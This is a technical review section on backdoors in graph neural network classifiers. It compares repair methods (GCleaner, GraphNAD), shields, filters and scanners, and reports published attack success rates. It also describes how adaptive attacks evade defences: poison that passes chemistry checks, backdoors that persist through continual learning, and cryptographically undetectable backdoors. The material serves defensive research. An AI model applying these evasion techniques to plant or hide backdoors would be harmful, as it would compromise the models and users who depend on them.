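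### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean graphs. This often fails because clean graphs contain no trigger and the backdoored model already classifies most of them correctly. The training error is small, so training barely changes the weights that respond to the trigger.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, measured the problem on PROTEINS models backdoored with GTA. The average ASR was 93.9% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it depended on the amount of clean data and the kind of GNN (GIN, the graph isomorphism network, adds up the neighbours' values):

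| Clean data used | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 38.9% | 22.9% |

According to the abstract, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring the ASR below 25%, but in the paper's table only GIN falls below that threshold. For PROTEINS, 20% is about 223 graphs.

Lin and colleagues, a separate group, also found that fine-tuning was a weak defense. Against GTA, it left an average ASR of 90% on AIDS and 91% on PROTEINS. On ENZYMES the ASR fell to 32%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.6% to 28.5%. On node classifiers for the citation network Cora, fine-tuning lowered the ASR of the UGBA attack only from 90% to 77%.

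Fine-pruning, a 2018 method for image models, deletes the neurons that clean inputs activate only weakly, since these may serve the trigger, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. It is the third most popular baseline in the 183 papers on backdoor defence that Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *SoK*. In GraphProt's experiments on graphs, where it was a baseline, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of at least 30%.

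A later pruning method, ANP, deletes the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial changes. In Lin and colleagues' tests on graph classifiers, it left the average attack success rate above 98% on all four datasets. Perhaps small GNNs have so few neurons that the same ones handle both the trigger and the real task, but nobody tested that explanation in these studies.

### GCleaner: recover a trigger, then unlearn it

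GCleaner, from *No Matter What You Do*, trains the model to unlearn an approximate trigger, which clean graphs alone don't provide. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean graphs, but doesn't have to know the target class.

The search relies on a side effect of backdoors. A backdoored model produces similar outputs for graphs with the same kind of trigger. GCleaner's developers measured the average similarity between a model's outputs for different graphs. In a clean model, inserting a trigger into the graphs raised this average only from 0.37 to 0.42. In models backdoored by four different attacks, the average for triggered graphs was 0.79 to 0.91.

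The recovery works as follows:

1. An explanation method, GNNExplainer, scores how much each node of a clean graph contributes to the prediction.
2. GCleaner takes the $n$ least important nodes and feeds their features to a small neural network, which generates new features and edges for them.
3. It replaces the old nodes with this candidate trigger and trains the generator until different graphs, once altered, produce similar outputs.

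If $G'_p$ and $G'_q$ are two altered graphs and $F$ is the model, the generator should minimise

$$\sum_{p,q} \max\big(0,\ T - \cos(F(G'_p), F(G'_q))\big)$$

where $T$ is the similarity to aim for. (The printed loss has a minus sign in front of the cosine, which would make the graphs less alike. The formula here follows the description in words.)

Replacing unimportant nodes makes the search more demanding, because a pattern placed there can control the prediction only if it outweighs the nodes that normally decide it. When GCleaner placed the candidate at random on AIDS graphs, the recovered triggers still fooled the model 82% to 100% of the time, but the real triggers still had an attack success rate of 15% to 31% after the repair. With GNNExplainer, that range was 2% to 7%. So a pattern that fools the model may not be good for repairing it. Similarity to the real trigger isn't a reliable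 guide either, since the randomly placed patterns were closer to it for three of the four attacks.

The second stage uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one on clean graphs and freezes it as the teacher. The other is the student, which GCleaner repairs by minimising

$$\|F_s(G') - F_s(G)\|^2 + \|F_s(G) - F_t(G)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_l \|H_l(G') - H_l(G)\|$$

Here $F_s$ and $F_t$ are the raw class scores of the student and teacher, $G$ is a clean graph, and $G'$ is the same graph with the recovered trigger. Suppose the student scores a toxic molecule 4 for "toxic" and 1 for "benign", and the trigger changes these to 0 and 6. The first term is then $16 + 25 = 41$, and training shrinks it by bringing the two sets of scores closer together.

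A model that ignored its input would satisfy the first term perfectly, so the second term keeps the student's answers on clean graphs close to the teacher's. In the third, $H_l$ is a heat map of how much each node matters at layer $l$, and the trigger shouldn't change that either. For an AIDS model with an SBA backdoor, adding the terms one at a time gave:

| Terms used | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
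| None (no repair) | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| First | 9.7% | 79.1% |
| First and second | 13.0% | 92.4% |
| All three | 6.6% | 95.4% |

The first term provides most of the protection against the backdoor, but used alone it leaves the model slightly less accurate than always giving the more common answer, which would be right 80% of the time.

The defender also has to guess how many nodes to recover. With one node, the ASR in the same setting was still 23.1%. With the largest trigger tried, clean accuracy was only 80.6%.

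### GraphNAD: copy the teacher's internal patterns

GraphNAD, a method by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, does not try to recover the trigger. It also starts with a fine-tuned teacher and a backdoored student, but trains the student only on clean graphs. The student learns to predict the correct labels and to imitate the teacher's intermediate layers, which is a form of distillation.

It first compares attention, meaning how strongly each layer responds to each node. For node $v$ at layer $l$, this is

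$$A_l(v) = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)} \sum_{c} |F_{l,c}(v)|^p$$

where $F_{l,c}(v)$ is the node's $c$-th number at that layer, $\deg(v)$ is its number of edges, and $p$ is 2 by default. If a node has the numbers 3 and −1 and more edges than any other, its attention is $9 + 1 = 10$. A node with the numbers 1 and 1 and half as many edges gets $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Squaring exaggerates the differences between nodes, which is meant to expose small differences between teacher and student. GraphNAD rescales each layer's attention values to a total length of 1 and penalises the distance between the two models' values.

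It then compares how the representation changes from one layer to another:

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\|F^i - F^j\|}$$

It does this for every pair of layers, using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another. The total loss also includes the ordinary classification error on clean graphs.

It isn't obvious why the student ends up much safer than its teacher, a backdoored model fine-tuned on a few clean graphs. Such fine-tuning usually leaves the backdoor active, and a student that matched the teacher perfectly would inherit it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that attention magnifies the small changes that fine-tuning made. That could explain why the student is safer than the original backdoored model, but not why it is also safer than the teacher.

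Their ablation shows that the extra terms matter. Without either term, the attack success rate was 38.7%. Matching only the relations between layers lowered it to 10.3%, matching only attention to 3.6%, and matching both to 0.6%. They credit the relations with preserving accuracy, but accuracy was about 90% with either term alone and 97.5% with both.

### Results on graph classifiers

In the main tests, both methods repaired GIN models. The attackers had poisoned 5% of the training graphs with triggers that were 20% of the average graph's size. The defender had a set of clean graphs 3% the size of the dataset (60 graphs for AIDS and 150 for COLLAB). These came from the test set, so they resembled the training data more closely than a real defender's might.

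GCleaner faced SBA, GTA, Motif-Backdoor and Exp-BA, which puts the trigger on the nodes that matter most to the prediction. GraphNAD faced the first three. Fingerprint is a set of 1,661 fingerprints represented as graphs, in four classes. The table averages over the attacks:

| Method and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCleaner, Bitcoin | 85.2% | 1.1% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
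| GCleaner, COLLAB | 80.4% | 3.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| GCleaner, AIDS | 96.9% | 4.9% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| GCleaner, Fingerprint | 97.8% | 5.5% | 60.9% | 59.8% |
| GraphNAD, PROTEINS | 78.2% | 1.5% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| GraphNAD, COLLAB | 83.8% | 0.6% | 79.9% | 75.6% |
| GraphNAD, AIDS | 86.1% | 0.6% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| GraphNAD, Fingerprint | 96.9% | 1.8% | 61.0% | 59.4% |

Both papers report ASRs below 10% even with 1% clean data, or 20 AIDS graphs.

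Neither paper compares its method with fine-pruning. The baseline that both call "Prune" removes dissimilar neighbours from the input graph and doesn't change the model's neurons. GraphNAD's paper doesn't compare it with GCleaner either, but two of the COLLAB tests appear to use the same backdoored models in both papers, because all the figures for the undefended model and the baselines match. In those tests, GraphNAD reduced the ASR to 0.7% and 0.5%, while GCleaner reduced it to 2.5% and 4.9%, but GraphNAD's accuracy was about four points lower. A defender who cares most about clean accuracy might prefer GCleaner.

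A defender may have no clean graphs like those the model was trained on. After GCleaner repaired AIDS models with graphs from NCI1 or COLLAB, the ASR was 9% to 13% and accuracy was 88% to 93%. The COLLAB result is surprising because its graphs are researchers' collaboration networks, while the AIDS models classify molecules. GraphNAD was less consistent. With graphs from NCI1 or the similar dataset NCI109, it left ASRs of 0% to 18%, and accuracy fell to about 82% or less in three of the six tests.

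Both methods have only been tested on graph classification, and GraphNAD was designed for models with three layers.

### What does a low ASR prove?

It is hard to tell from the Bitcoin results whether repair preserves a useful model. About 72% of those graphs belong to the class that the attacker didn't target. A model that always predicted that class would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of about 72%, higher than that of any of the repaired or backdoored models.

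PROTEINS raises a subtler problem. It has two classes, and 40% of the graphs are in the target class. After GraphNAD repaired the SBA model, only 1.5% of triggered graphs went to the target class, while accuracy on clean graphs was 71.3%. If the trigger no longer had any effect, clean graphs from the other class would rarely go to the target class either. Nearly all the model's mistakes would then be on the target class, and it would recognise only about 31% of those graphs. If it recognises many more, the trigger probably still has an effect and now pushes graphs away from the target class. (The calculation assumes that the test set has the same class balance as the dataset and that the testers didn't trigger only graphs the model had classified correctly.)

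Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. One repair lowered the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points. On AIDS, losing ten points on the smaller class would lower overall accuracy by only two. GCleaner's and GraphNAD's developers both acknowledge some loss of accuracy on the target class, although they say the heat maps and layer relations reduce it. A defender with 60 AIDS graphs would have only about 12 from the smaller class to check for this loss.

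A repaired model with an ASR of zero may still contain a dormant backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired image models on a small dataset that included a few triggered examples. The backdoor quickly came back, while clean models given the same training did not learn it. Models that had been repaired using the real trigger and correct labels also resisted relearning it. This suggests that GCleaner's repairs will last only if the trigger it recovers is close enough to the real one, but its developers didn't run this retraining test.

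The published ASRs also come from triggers that the researchers planted, whereas a real owner doesn't have the attacker's trigger. The owner could test the repaired model with the trigger that GCleaner recovered, but GCleaner has just trained the model to ignore that trigger, so passing would prove very little. Success against familiar attacks also doesn't carry over to new ones. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an image backdoor from patterns that already occur in clean data, and its ASR stayed above 96% after distillation on clean images.

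### Repairing a model that may be clean

Since both methods work without knowing the target class, an owner could apply one as a precaution. If the model did have a backdoor, removing it would be worth losing a point or two of accuracy. But the owner wouldn't know whether the repair had removed anything.

Neither paper reports testing its repair on a clean model, though the owner would also want to know what effect it has there. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences often omit this test. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports a similar test of CoGBD, a training-time defence. On graphs without triggers, node classifiers trained with CoGBD were about as accurate as those trained ordinarily. But CoGBD trains a new model, so this doesn't show that repairing a finished one is equally safe.

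GCleaner seems the riskier of the two on a clean model, because its search could find a natural trigger, such as a toxic group of atoms. The unlearning stage would then train the model to give the same answer with and without that group. A chemist should therefore check the recovered pattern before GCleaner erases it. GraphNAD avoids this danger because it trains only on clean graphs with their correct labels.

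## What happens when the attacker plans for the defence?

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the victim will use and designs the backdoor to evade it. Most of the defences covered so far have been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them, so their published results may be too optimistic. The few adaptive tests mostly favour the attacker, and cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find some kinds of backdoor. A valid certificate for subgraph voting still holds against adaptive attacks and undetectable backdoors, because its proof assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model.

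### Attacks on filters and scanners

A filter or scanner looks for a difference that a backdoor usually causes, and an attacker who controls the training can try to shrink that difference. MDTD uses distance from the decision boundary. Rajabi and colleagues tested attackers who retrained the model to move triggered inputs closer to the boundary and clean ones farther away. The detection rate fell, but so did either the attack success rate (ASR) or the accuracy on clean inputs. They report that the reduced accuracy was below 50% and consider such a model unfit for use.

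The MDTD paper reports an adaptive test on the AIDS molecules as well as on images, but it states the 50% accuracy figure for neural networks in general, and what that figure means depends on the dataset. A clean CIFAR-10 model in the same paper was 83% accurate, so falling below 50% would ruin it. On the flower photographs, the clean model was only 51% accurate, and all six ordinary backdoored models were already below 50%. On AIDS, always giving the more common answer would be right 80% of the time, so a backdoored model would be useless well before its accuracy fell to 50%. The result also shows only that one way of evading MDTD greatly reduced accuracy, and a better attacker might find a way that reduces it less.

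Trigger inversion has a similar weakness on image models. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *Gradient Shaping* that attackers can make the trigger much harder to find by gradient-based search without making the attack less effective.

The clearest results for adaptive attacks on graphs are those already described for node classifiers, where UGBA and DPGBA each defeated the filter it was designed to evade.

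### Large, repeated and fragmented triggers

Subgraph voting fails if most of the subgraphs activate the backdoor. An attacker could aim for this with a larger trigger, several copies of a small one, or a trigger that works in fragments.

Researchers have tested only the first of these directly. GraphProt and the earlier voting defence by Zhang and colleagues both did badly against the largest triggers, although the researchers only enlarged an existing trigger and did not adapt the attack in any other way.

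None of GraphProt's published tests puts several copies of a trigger in one graph. Suppose a graph has 74 nodes, the COLLAB average, and GraphProt-R draws 14 different nodes for each subgraph. Suppose also that the backdoor fires if a subgraph contains at least two nodes from the same copy of a five-node trigger. If the filter removes nothing and the model is otherwise always right, the vote does this well:

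| Copies of the trigger | Subgraphs that don't fire the backdoor | Five-vote majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 64% |
| 3 | 42% | 36% |

Three copies of the trigger cover only 15 of the 74 nodes. That would be conspicuous in a molecule, but someone with many fake accounts could probably manage it in a social network. The copies would not produce a false certificate, because the certificate counts every altered node, whether the nodes form one trigger or three. The answer would go uncertified.

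The closest test of fragments is the federated attack described earlier, which planted several small triggers separately. Nobody seems to have trained a backdoor specifically against GraphProt and measured the result, though that test would matter most to someone relying on the defence.

### Triggers that pass a chemistry check

Many graph attacks rewire atoms without regard to chemistry. A carbon atom with seven bonds is valid as a graph, but chemistry software would reject it. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check based on this, called ChemGuard. Each record contains a graph and a text string that describes the same molecule. ChemGuard accepts the record if standard software can turn the string into a valid molecule and if that molecule's atoms and bonds match the submitted graph.

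This looks attractive for a finished model because it needs no weights, queries or clean graphs. It is less useful for a service that accepts only strings, since the service builds the graph from the string and the two always match.

Nguyen and colleagues applied ChemGuard to both the training data and the test molecules in four datasets: BBBP (whether a compound enters the brain), BACE (whether it inhibits a particular enzyme), SIDER (side effects) and Tox21 (toxicity). Attackers tried to poison 10% of the training data. For GTA, Motif-Backdoor, UGBA and DPGBA, only 5% to 26% of the poisoned molecules passed ChemGuard's check, even though the researchers had tried to turn each attack's edits into valid chemistry. On a GCN trained on BACE, Motif-Backdoor's ASR fell from 83% to 13% and UGBA's from 67% to 15%. On BBBP, the four attacks' ASRs stayed between 46% and 54%.

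The four other GNN designs tested did much worse. With ChemGuard in place, UGBA's ASR on BACE was between 93% and 96%. About 10% of the attempted poisons had passed the check, and these roughly a dozen molecules were apparently enough for the attack to succeed.

These figures also make it doubtful that ChemGuard would help the owner of a finished model. A triggered molecule that fails the check counts as a failed attack, so

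$$\text{ASR} = q \cdot r \le q$$

where $q$ is the share of triggered test molecules that pass and $r$ is the attack's success rate among those. If the ASR is 96%, at least 96% of the triggered test molecules must have passed, although only about 10% of the training poisons did. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If both figures are right, ChemGuard worked on the GCN mainly by keeping poison out of the training data. A model that had already learned UGBA's trigger would get almost no protection from checking queries.

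An attacker who knows about ChemGuard can also restrict the search to valid molecules. Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, ChemBack, attaches a small chemical fragment to each molecule and favours results that resemble real members of the target class. It needs no access to the victim's model. It discards any molecule that fails ChemGuard's check, so all the poisoned molecules it submits pass. They also passed versions of the check built on two other chemistry programs.

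The researchers tested ChemBack against seven defences, without ChemGuard. Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy on clean molecules:

| Defence | BBBP | BACE | SIDER | Tox21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4%, 81.1% | 98.9%, 70.6% | 99.2%, 60.8% | 81.8%, 96.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 68.7%, 81.0% | 97.8%, 70.5% | 98.5%, 60.7% | 81.1%, 96.2% |
| DShield | 66.6%, 80.7% | 96.4%, 70.4% | 96.4%, 60.6% | 79.9%, 96.1% |
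| RGCN | 67.1%, 80.8% | 96.9%, 70.3% | 96.9%, 60.5% | 80.3%, 96.1% |
| RIGBD | 61.4%, 80.3% | 92.4%, 69.9% | 92.7%, 60.1% | 74.6%, 95.9% |
| PGNNCert | 68.3%, 80.9% | 97.2%, 70.2% | 93.5%, 60.3% | 78.9%, 96.0% |
| GNNGuard | 66.2%, 80.7% | 96.7%, 70.2% | 96.8%, 60.3% | 80.5%, 96.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 64.8%, 80.5% | 95.6%, 69.9% | 95.4%, 60.1% | 78.9%, 96.0% |

RIGBD did best on every dataset, but never lowered the ASR by more than eight points. It did far better against older attacks. On SIDER, it lowered Motif-Backdoor's ASR from 83% to 41% and UGBA's from 86% to 41%.

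None of the seven is a defence for a finished model. DShield, RIGBD, PGNNCert and Spectral Signatures need the training data, which Spectral Signatures searches for examples with unusual internal representations. RGCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN change how the GNN is built or trained. DShield and RIGBD were also designed to find suspicious nodes in one large graph, so their results on collections of molecules depend on how the researchers adapted them.

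Resemblance to the target class mainly helps hide the poison. When the researchers removed the preference for it, ChemBack's ASR without a defence hardly changed, but Spectral Signatures then cut the ASR to 31% on BBBP and 39% on SIDER. A defence that looks strong against a careless version of an attack can therefore do almost nothing once the attacker hides the poison well.

The paper doesn't report how often a clean model assigns triggered molecules to the target class, so it's unclear how much of the 69% on BBBP comes from the backdoor. This is much less of a concern for BACE and SIDER, where the values are near 99%. ChemBack also lowered clean accuracy on BBBP by five points, which a careful buyer might notice. Nobody tested it against GraphProt, GCleaner or GraphNAD, the methods that a buyer could use.

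### Backdoors that survive further training

An owner might hope that a backdoor will fade as the model learns new tasks. In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another, using methods that keep it from forgetting the earlier ones. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied node classifiers in this setting. The attacker controls the first task's training and can poison a small share of its data, but has no influence afterwards.

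One of their datasets was CoraFull, a citation network with 70 classes, which they split into 35 tasks of two classes each. They measured the ASR in two ways. In the task-incremental version, the model is given the task a node belongs to and chooses between that task's two classes. In the class-incremental version, it chooses among all the classes it has learned so far.

Ordinary backdoors faded. After the last task, the random-subgraph attack SBA had an ASR of 3% in the class-incremental version, as did GTA. Their task-incremental ASRs were 55% and 50%, but with two classes a clean model could also score about 50%, because the ASR's definition doesn't exclude nodes that already belong to the target class. These higher figures are therefore not evidence that the backdoors partly survived.

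BadGCL, an attack the researchers designed for this setting, remained effective. After all 35 tasks, its ASR was 99.5% in the task-incremental version and 98.7% in the class-incremental one. The attacker makes learning the backdoor resemble learning the real first task, so the methods that protect the first task also protect the backdoor. With a system that keeps separate parameters for each task, the ASR stayed at 100%.

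Li and colleagues then tried five defences on CoraFull. Each result gives the ASR, then the average accuracy over all tasks:

| Defence | Where it acts | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5%, 92.5% | 98.7%, 77.9% |
| AGNNCert | Queries to the finished model | 99.3%, 92.4% | 98.5%, 77.8% |
| AACL | First-task training and later queries | 96.8%, 90.0% | 96.3%, 74.6% |
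| Outlier detection | First-task graph | 96.5%, 91.9% | 95.6%, 76.6% |
| RIGBD | First-task graph and training | 94.9%, 90.9% | 94.2%, 75.2% |
| A²GBD | First-task graph | 91.8%, 84.3% | 89.4%, 68.9% |

AACL trains the model on correctly labelled examples that contain a decoy trigger. A²GBD, which cuts edges and smooths features around suspicious nodes, lowered the ASR most but reduced accuracy by eight or nine points. BadGCL resists defences partly by keeping the trigger's structure inconspicuous. When BadGCL omitted this precaution, RIGBD lowered its class-incremental ASR to 70%.

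Only AGNNCert, which takes a vote over subgraphs, works entirely on the finished model, and it had little effect. Li and colleagues explain that voting can't erase what the model has learned. That's true, but voting doesn't need to if it keeps the trigger out of most of the subgraphs.

The trigger's attachment to its target node is described as small. If it is a single edge and the defender divides the edges among the subgraphs, the trigger can influence the target node in only one subgraph. With 30 subgraphs, that would be one vote in 30. An ASR of 99.3% therefore suggests that the test used very few subgraphs, that the trigger had several attachments, or that the votes were already close. The accuracy loss of only 0.2 points also suggests few subgraphs, because a GNN usually becomes less accurate when it loses most of a node's neighbours. The description of the test doesn't give the number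 of subgraphs, so the result is more a warning about AGNNCert's settings than evidence against voting in general.

The main experiment is also discouraging for repair, because the backdoor survived training on clean data from all 34 later tasks. The ASR even rose when the first task was repeated later in training. GCleaner and GraphNAD do more than ordinary training, so they might remove BadGCL's backdoor, but neither has been tested against it.

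### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A better scanner might still catch all of these attacks. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical scanner can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The first result concerns black-box access and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker builds this check into the model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Model X-ray's 200,000 queries would therefore produce the same map for both models, as would 200 million.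 Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one.

The result assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, which most of the internet already relies on. It doesn't cover a defender who has the weights and might notice that part of the network checks signatures.

The second result does cover such a defender, but for a much narrower class of models. In random-feature learning, the training algorithm draws one layer of weights at random and trains only what comes after it. An attacker can draw the random weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a backdoor, then train the rest honestly. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one without the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which cryptographers have good reasons to believe.

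Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to build a backdoor that survives gradient-based fine-tuning, so an undetectable backdoor needn't be a fragile one.

For GNNs, the first result rules out a universal black-box scanner whenever the input can hold a signature, which commonly takes hundreds of bits. A 16-atom molecule has only 120 pairs of atoms, and chemistry forbids most ways of joining them, so an attacker may not be able to hide a signature without turning the molecule into something else. A node in a citation network can have more than a thousand features, which is enough. But a standard GNN with two or three layers may be too simple to check a signature, and a much deeper one might arouse suspicion.

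The white-box proof doesn't cover the GNNs in the experiments described here, because their owners train all the layers. It would be surprising if message passing made undetectable backdoors impossible, but the proof doesn't show that a particular GCN could contain one.

Existing scanners are still worth running despite both results. GTA, SBA and Motif-Backdoor have no guarantee of escaping detection, and a scanner can catch attackers who don't plan for it. But a clean scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor, however good the scanner becomes.

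Voting has a better chance against this kind of backdoor, because it doesn't try to detect anything. Part of a signature can't activate the backdoor, so a small subgraph of a triggered input would usually leave it dormant. GraphProt assumes that fragments of a trigger are harmless, which is questionable for GTA but quite reasonable here, unless the attacker fits in several complete signatures. The model would still have to classify the subgraphs correctly.

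### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender with only black-box access can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Whether this works depends on the true rule that the model is supposed to have learned, not on the model.

Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 100, arithmetic wraps around after 100, and the true rule is to multiply by 3. A user submits 5, which might be a trigger. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and queries the model on 45 and 40 instead. The correct answers are 34 and 19 (135 and 120, less 101 each), and their difference is 15, the correct answer for 5.

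The model receives the number 5 only if the random choice produces it. Each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, whatever the user submitted, so the attacker can't steer the model towards a trigger. If the model is wrong on 2% of all inputs, the defender's answer is wrong at most 4% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors even rarer.

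This works because the rule is linear, so the correct answer for 45 is the sum of the answers for 5 and 40. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of this method work when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. When a few simple patterns in the input largely determine the labels, they can remove every backdoor from the model at once.

Applying this to a GNN raises two problems. The defender would need to disguise a graph by combining it with a random one, but adding two molecules doesn't give a molecule. The proof also requires a rule for recovering the answer for the original molecule from the answers for disguised ones, and nobody knows a simple formula for toxicity that would provide one.

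GraphProt also replaces the original input with randomised queries, but its subgraphs are still pieces of the submitted graph, so a trigger can influence what the model receives. Its certificate therefore covers only small triggers, while the number trick works for any trigger. Some chemical properties may have simple enough rules to fall between these two cases. For example, chemists estimate how a compound divides between oil and water by adding up contributions from its atoms, so a model of that property would be a natural place to try removing a backdoor without looking for it.

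## How do shielding, filtering, scanning and repair compare in use?

Which methods a defender can use depends mostly on their access to the model. A firm that can only send queries can shield the model but do little else. An owner who has the weights and a few dozen clean graphs has far more options, and repair followed by shielding seems best. The hardest job is judging GNNs that strangers upload, because nobody has shown that a scanner works reliably on them.

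| Method | Access | Clean data | Queries or computation | Output | Graph tasks tested | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphProt (shield) | Hard labels | None | 5 queries per graph | A class | Graph classification | Certificate for small triggers, only for the R variant without its filter | Most subgraphs don't activate the backdoor |
| GNNCert (shield) | Hard labels | None | One query per subgraph | A class | Graph classification | Certificate for a few altered edges or features | The trigger reaches few subgraphs |
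| MDTD (filter) | Weights | 100 to 500 graphs | One gradient search per graph | Accept or flag | Graph classification | Bound on false alarms only | Triggered graphs are unusually far from the boundary |
| Explainability filter | Weights | A small set | One explanation per graph | A class, after deleting suspect edges | Graph classification | None | A few edges dominate the prediction |
| Model X-ray (scanner) | Hard labels, even for unnatural inputs | 60 images, plus labelled models | 200,000 queries per model | Verdict and likely target class | None | None | The backdoor enlarges one class's region |
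| HTell (scanner) | The classifier's last layers | None, but needs labelled models | About 13 milliseconds per model | Verdict and likely target class | None | None | The enlarged region shows in the last layers |
| Neural Cleanse (scanner) | Weights | 200 graphs in its one graph test | One search per class | Verdict and candidate trigger | Graph classification | None | One small trigger works on every input |
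| GCleaner (repair) | Weights | 20 to 60 graphs on AIDS | One search and one training run | A changed model | Graph classification | None | Unlearning the recovered trigger disables the real one |
| GraphNAD (repair) | Weights | 20 to 60 graphs on AIDS | Two short training runs | A changed model | Graph classification | None | Brief fine-tuning exposes the backdoor |

None of these methods has been tested on node classifiers, where the strongest defences, such as PRAETORIAN, need the poisoned training graph. The guarantees are also narrow, since a certificate covers only one submitted graph at a time, and Rajabi and colleagues' bound for MDTD limits false alarms but not missed triggers.

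### Why the published scores can't be ranked

On AIDS molecules attacked with GTA, the GraphProt-T shield reduces the attack success rate to 14.2%, and the MDTD filter catches 96.3% of triggers. The Model X-ray scanner has an AUROC of 0.892 on CIFAR-10 images. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how often triggered inputs still get the wrong answer, the second how many triggered inputs are flagged, and the third how well the scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

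A filter's score can be partly converted into an attack success rate. If MDTD misses 3.7% of triggered graphs, at most 3.7% reach the target class. But MDTD also holds back 12.9% of clean graphs, which GraphProt would have classified. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a manual check costs and how much harm a missed trigger does. A scanner's score can't be converted because it describes the model, not any particular input.

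Even scores of the same kind vary a lot between papers. Yang, Lai and colleagues and Zhang, Sun and colleagues both used randomised smoothing as a baseline against GTA, and these are the ASRs that it left:

| Dataset | GraphProt's paper (GCN, five-node trigger) | GraphNAD's paper (GIN, trigger 20% of the average graph) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 40.5% | 54.9% |
| PROTEINS | 32.8% | 92.5% |
| COLLAB | 31.2% | 99.5% |

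A 20% trigger is about three nodes on AIDS, eight on PROTEINS and 15 on COLLAB. Trigger size might therefore explain the gaps on PROTEINS and COLLAB, but on AIDS smoothing did worse against the smaller trigger. The different GNNs probably matter too, and the two teams may have added different amounts of noise. GraphNAD's 0.5% and GraphProt-T's 17.4% on COLLAB therefore don't show that repair beats shielding.

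Measuring ASR is a further problem in node classification. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which concerns graphs with several types of node and edge, reports that earlier studies measured it inaccurately. If testers attach triggers to many nodes of one graph, a node may change class because of a neighbour's trigger rather than its own. The paper's revised measure isolates each trigger's effect.

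### The closest thing to a shared test

A few searches of preprints in October 2026 found no benchmark that tests a shield, a filter, a scanner and a repair on the same models. The closest is the comparison in GraphNAD's own paper, which covers three attacks on four datasets of graphs. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the results are:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 77.7% |
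| Anti-backdoor learning | 22.5% | 65.8% |
| Prune | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| GraphNAD | 1.1% | 76.1% |

Anti-backdoor learning is a training method from image research, and Prune removes nodes that don't resemble their neighbours. GraphNAD had the lowest ASR in every combination, but its developers ran the comparison and didn't include GraphProt, GCleaner or any scanner.

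In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested seven non-backdoor attacks on GNNs and eight defences on six datasets, running more than 453,000 experiments in a single framework. The experiments covered both poisoned training data and altered test inputs. Under this standard procedure, the attacks' performance differed substantially from what earlier work had suggested, and backdoor scores are unlikely to be more stable.

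### Three illustrations

The calculations in this part use assumed rates or published settings. They are illustrations, not test results.

Suppose 10,000 models arrive at a marketplace and 1% of them have a backdoor. A scanner with 90% detection and 5% false alarms flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%$$

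Only ten backdoored models pass, so a pass is still fairly reassuring. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, which is hard to confirm. Su and colleagues had 20 clean models per dataset, and even if none of the 20 raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.9% would take about 330 clean models with no false alarms.

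GraphProt-T leaves an average ASR of 15%, so 150 of 1,000 triggered graphs still get through. Clean models would have assigned about 130 of these to the target class anyway, but an attacker may not care about the cause. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who submits ten different triggered molecules has an 80% chance of getting at least one through.

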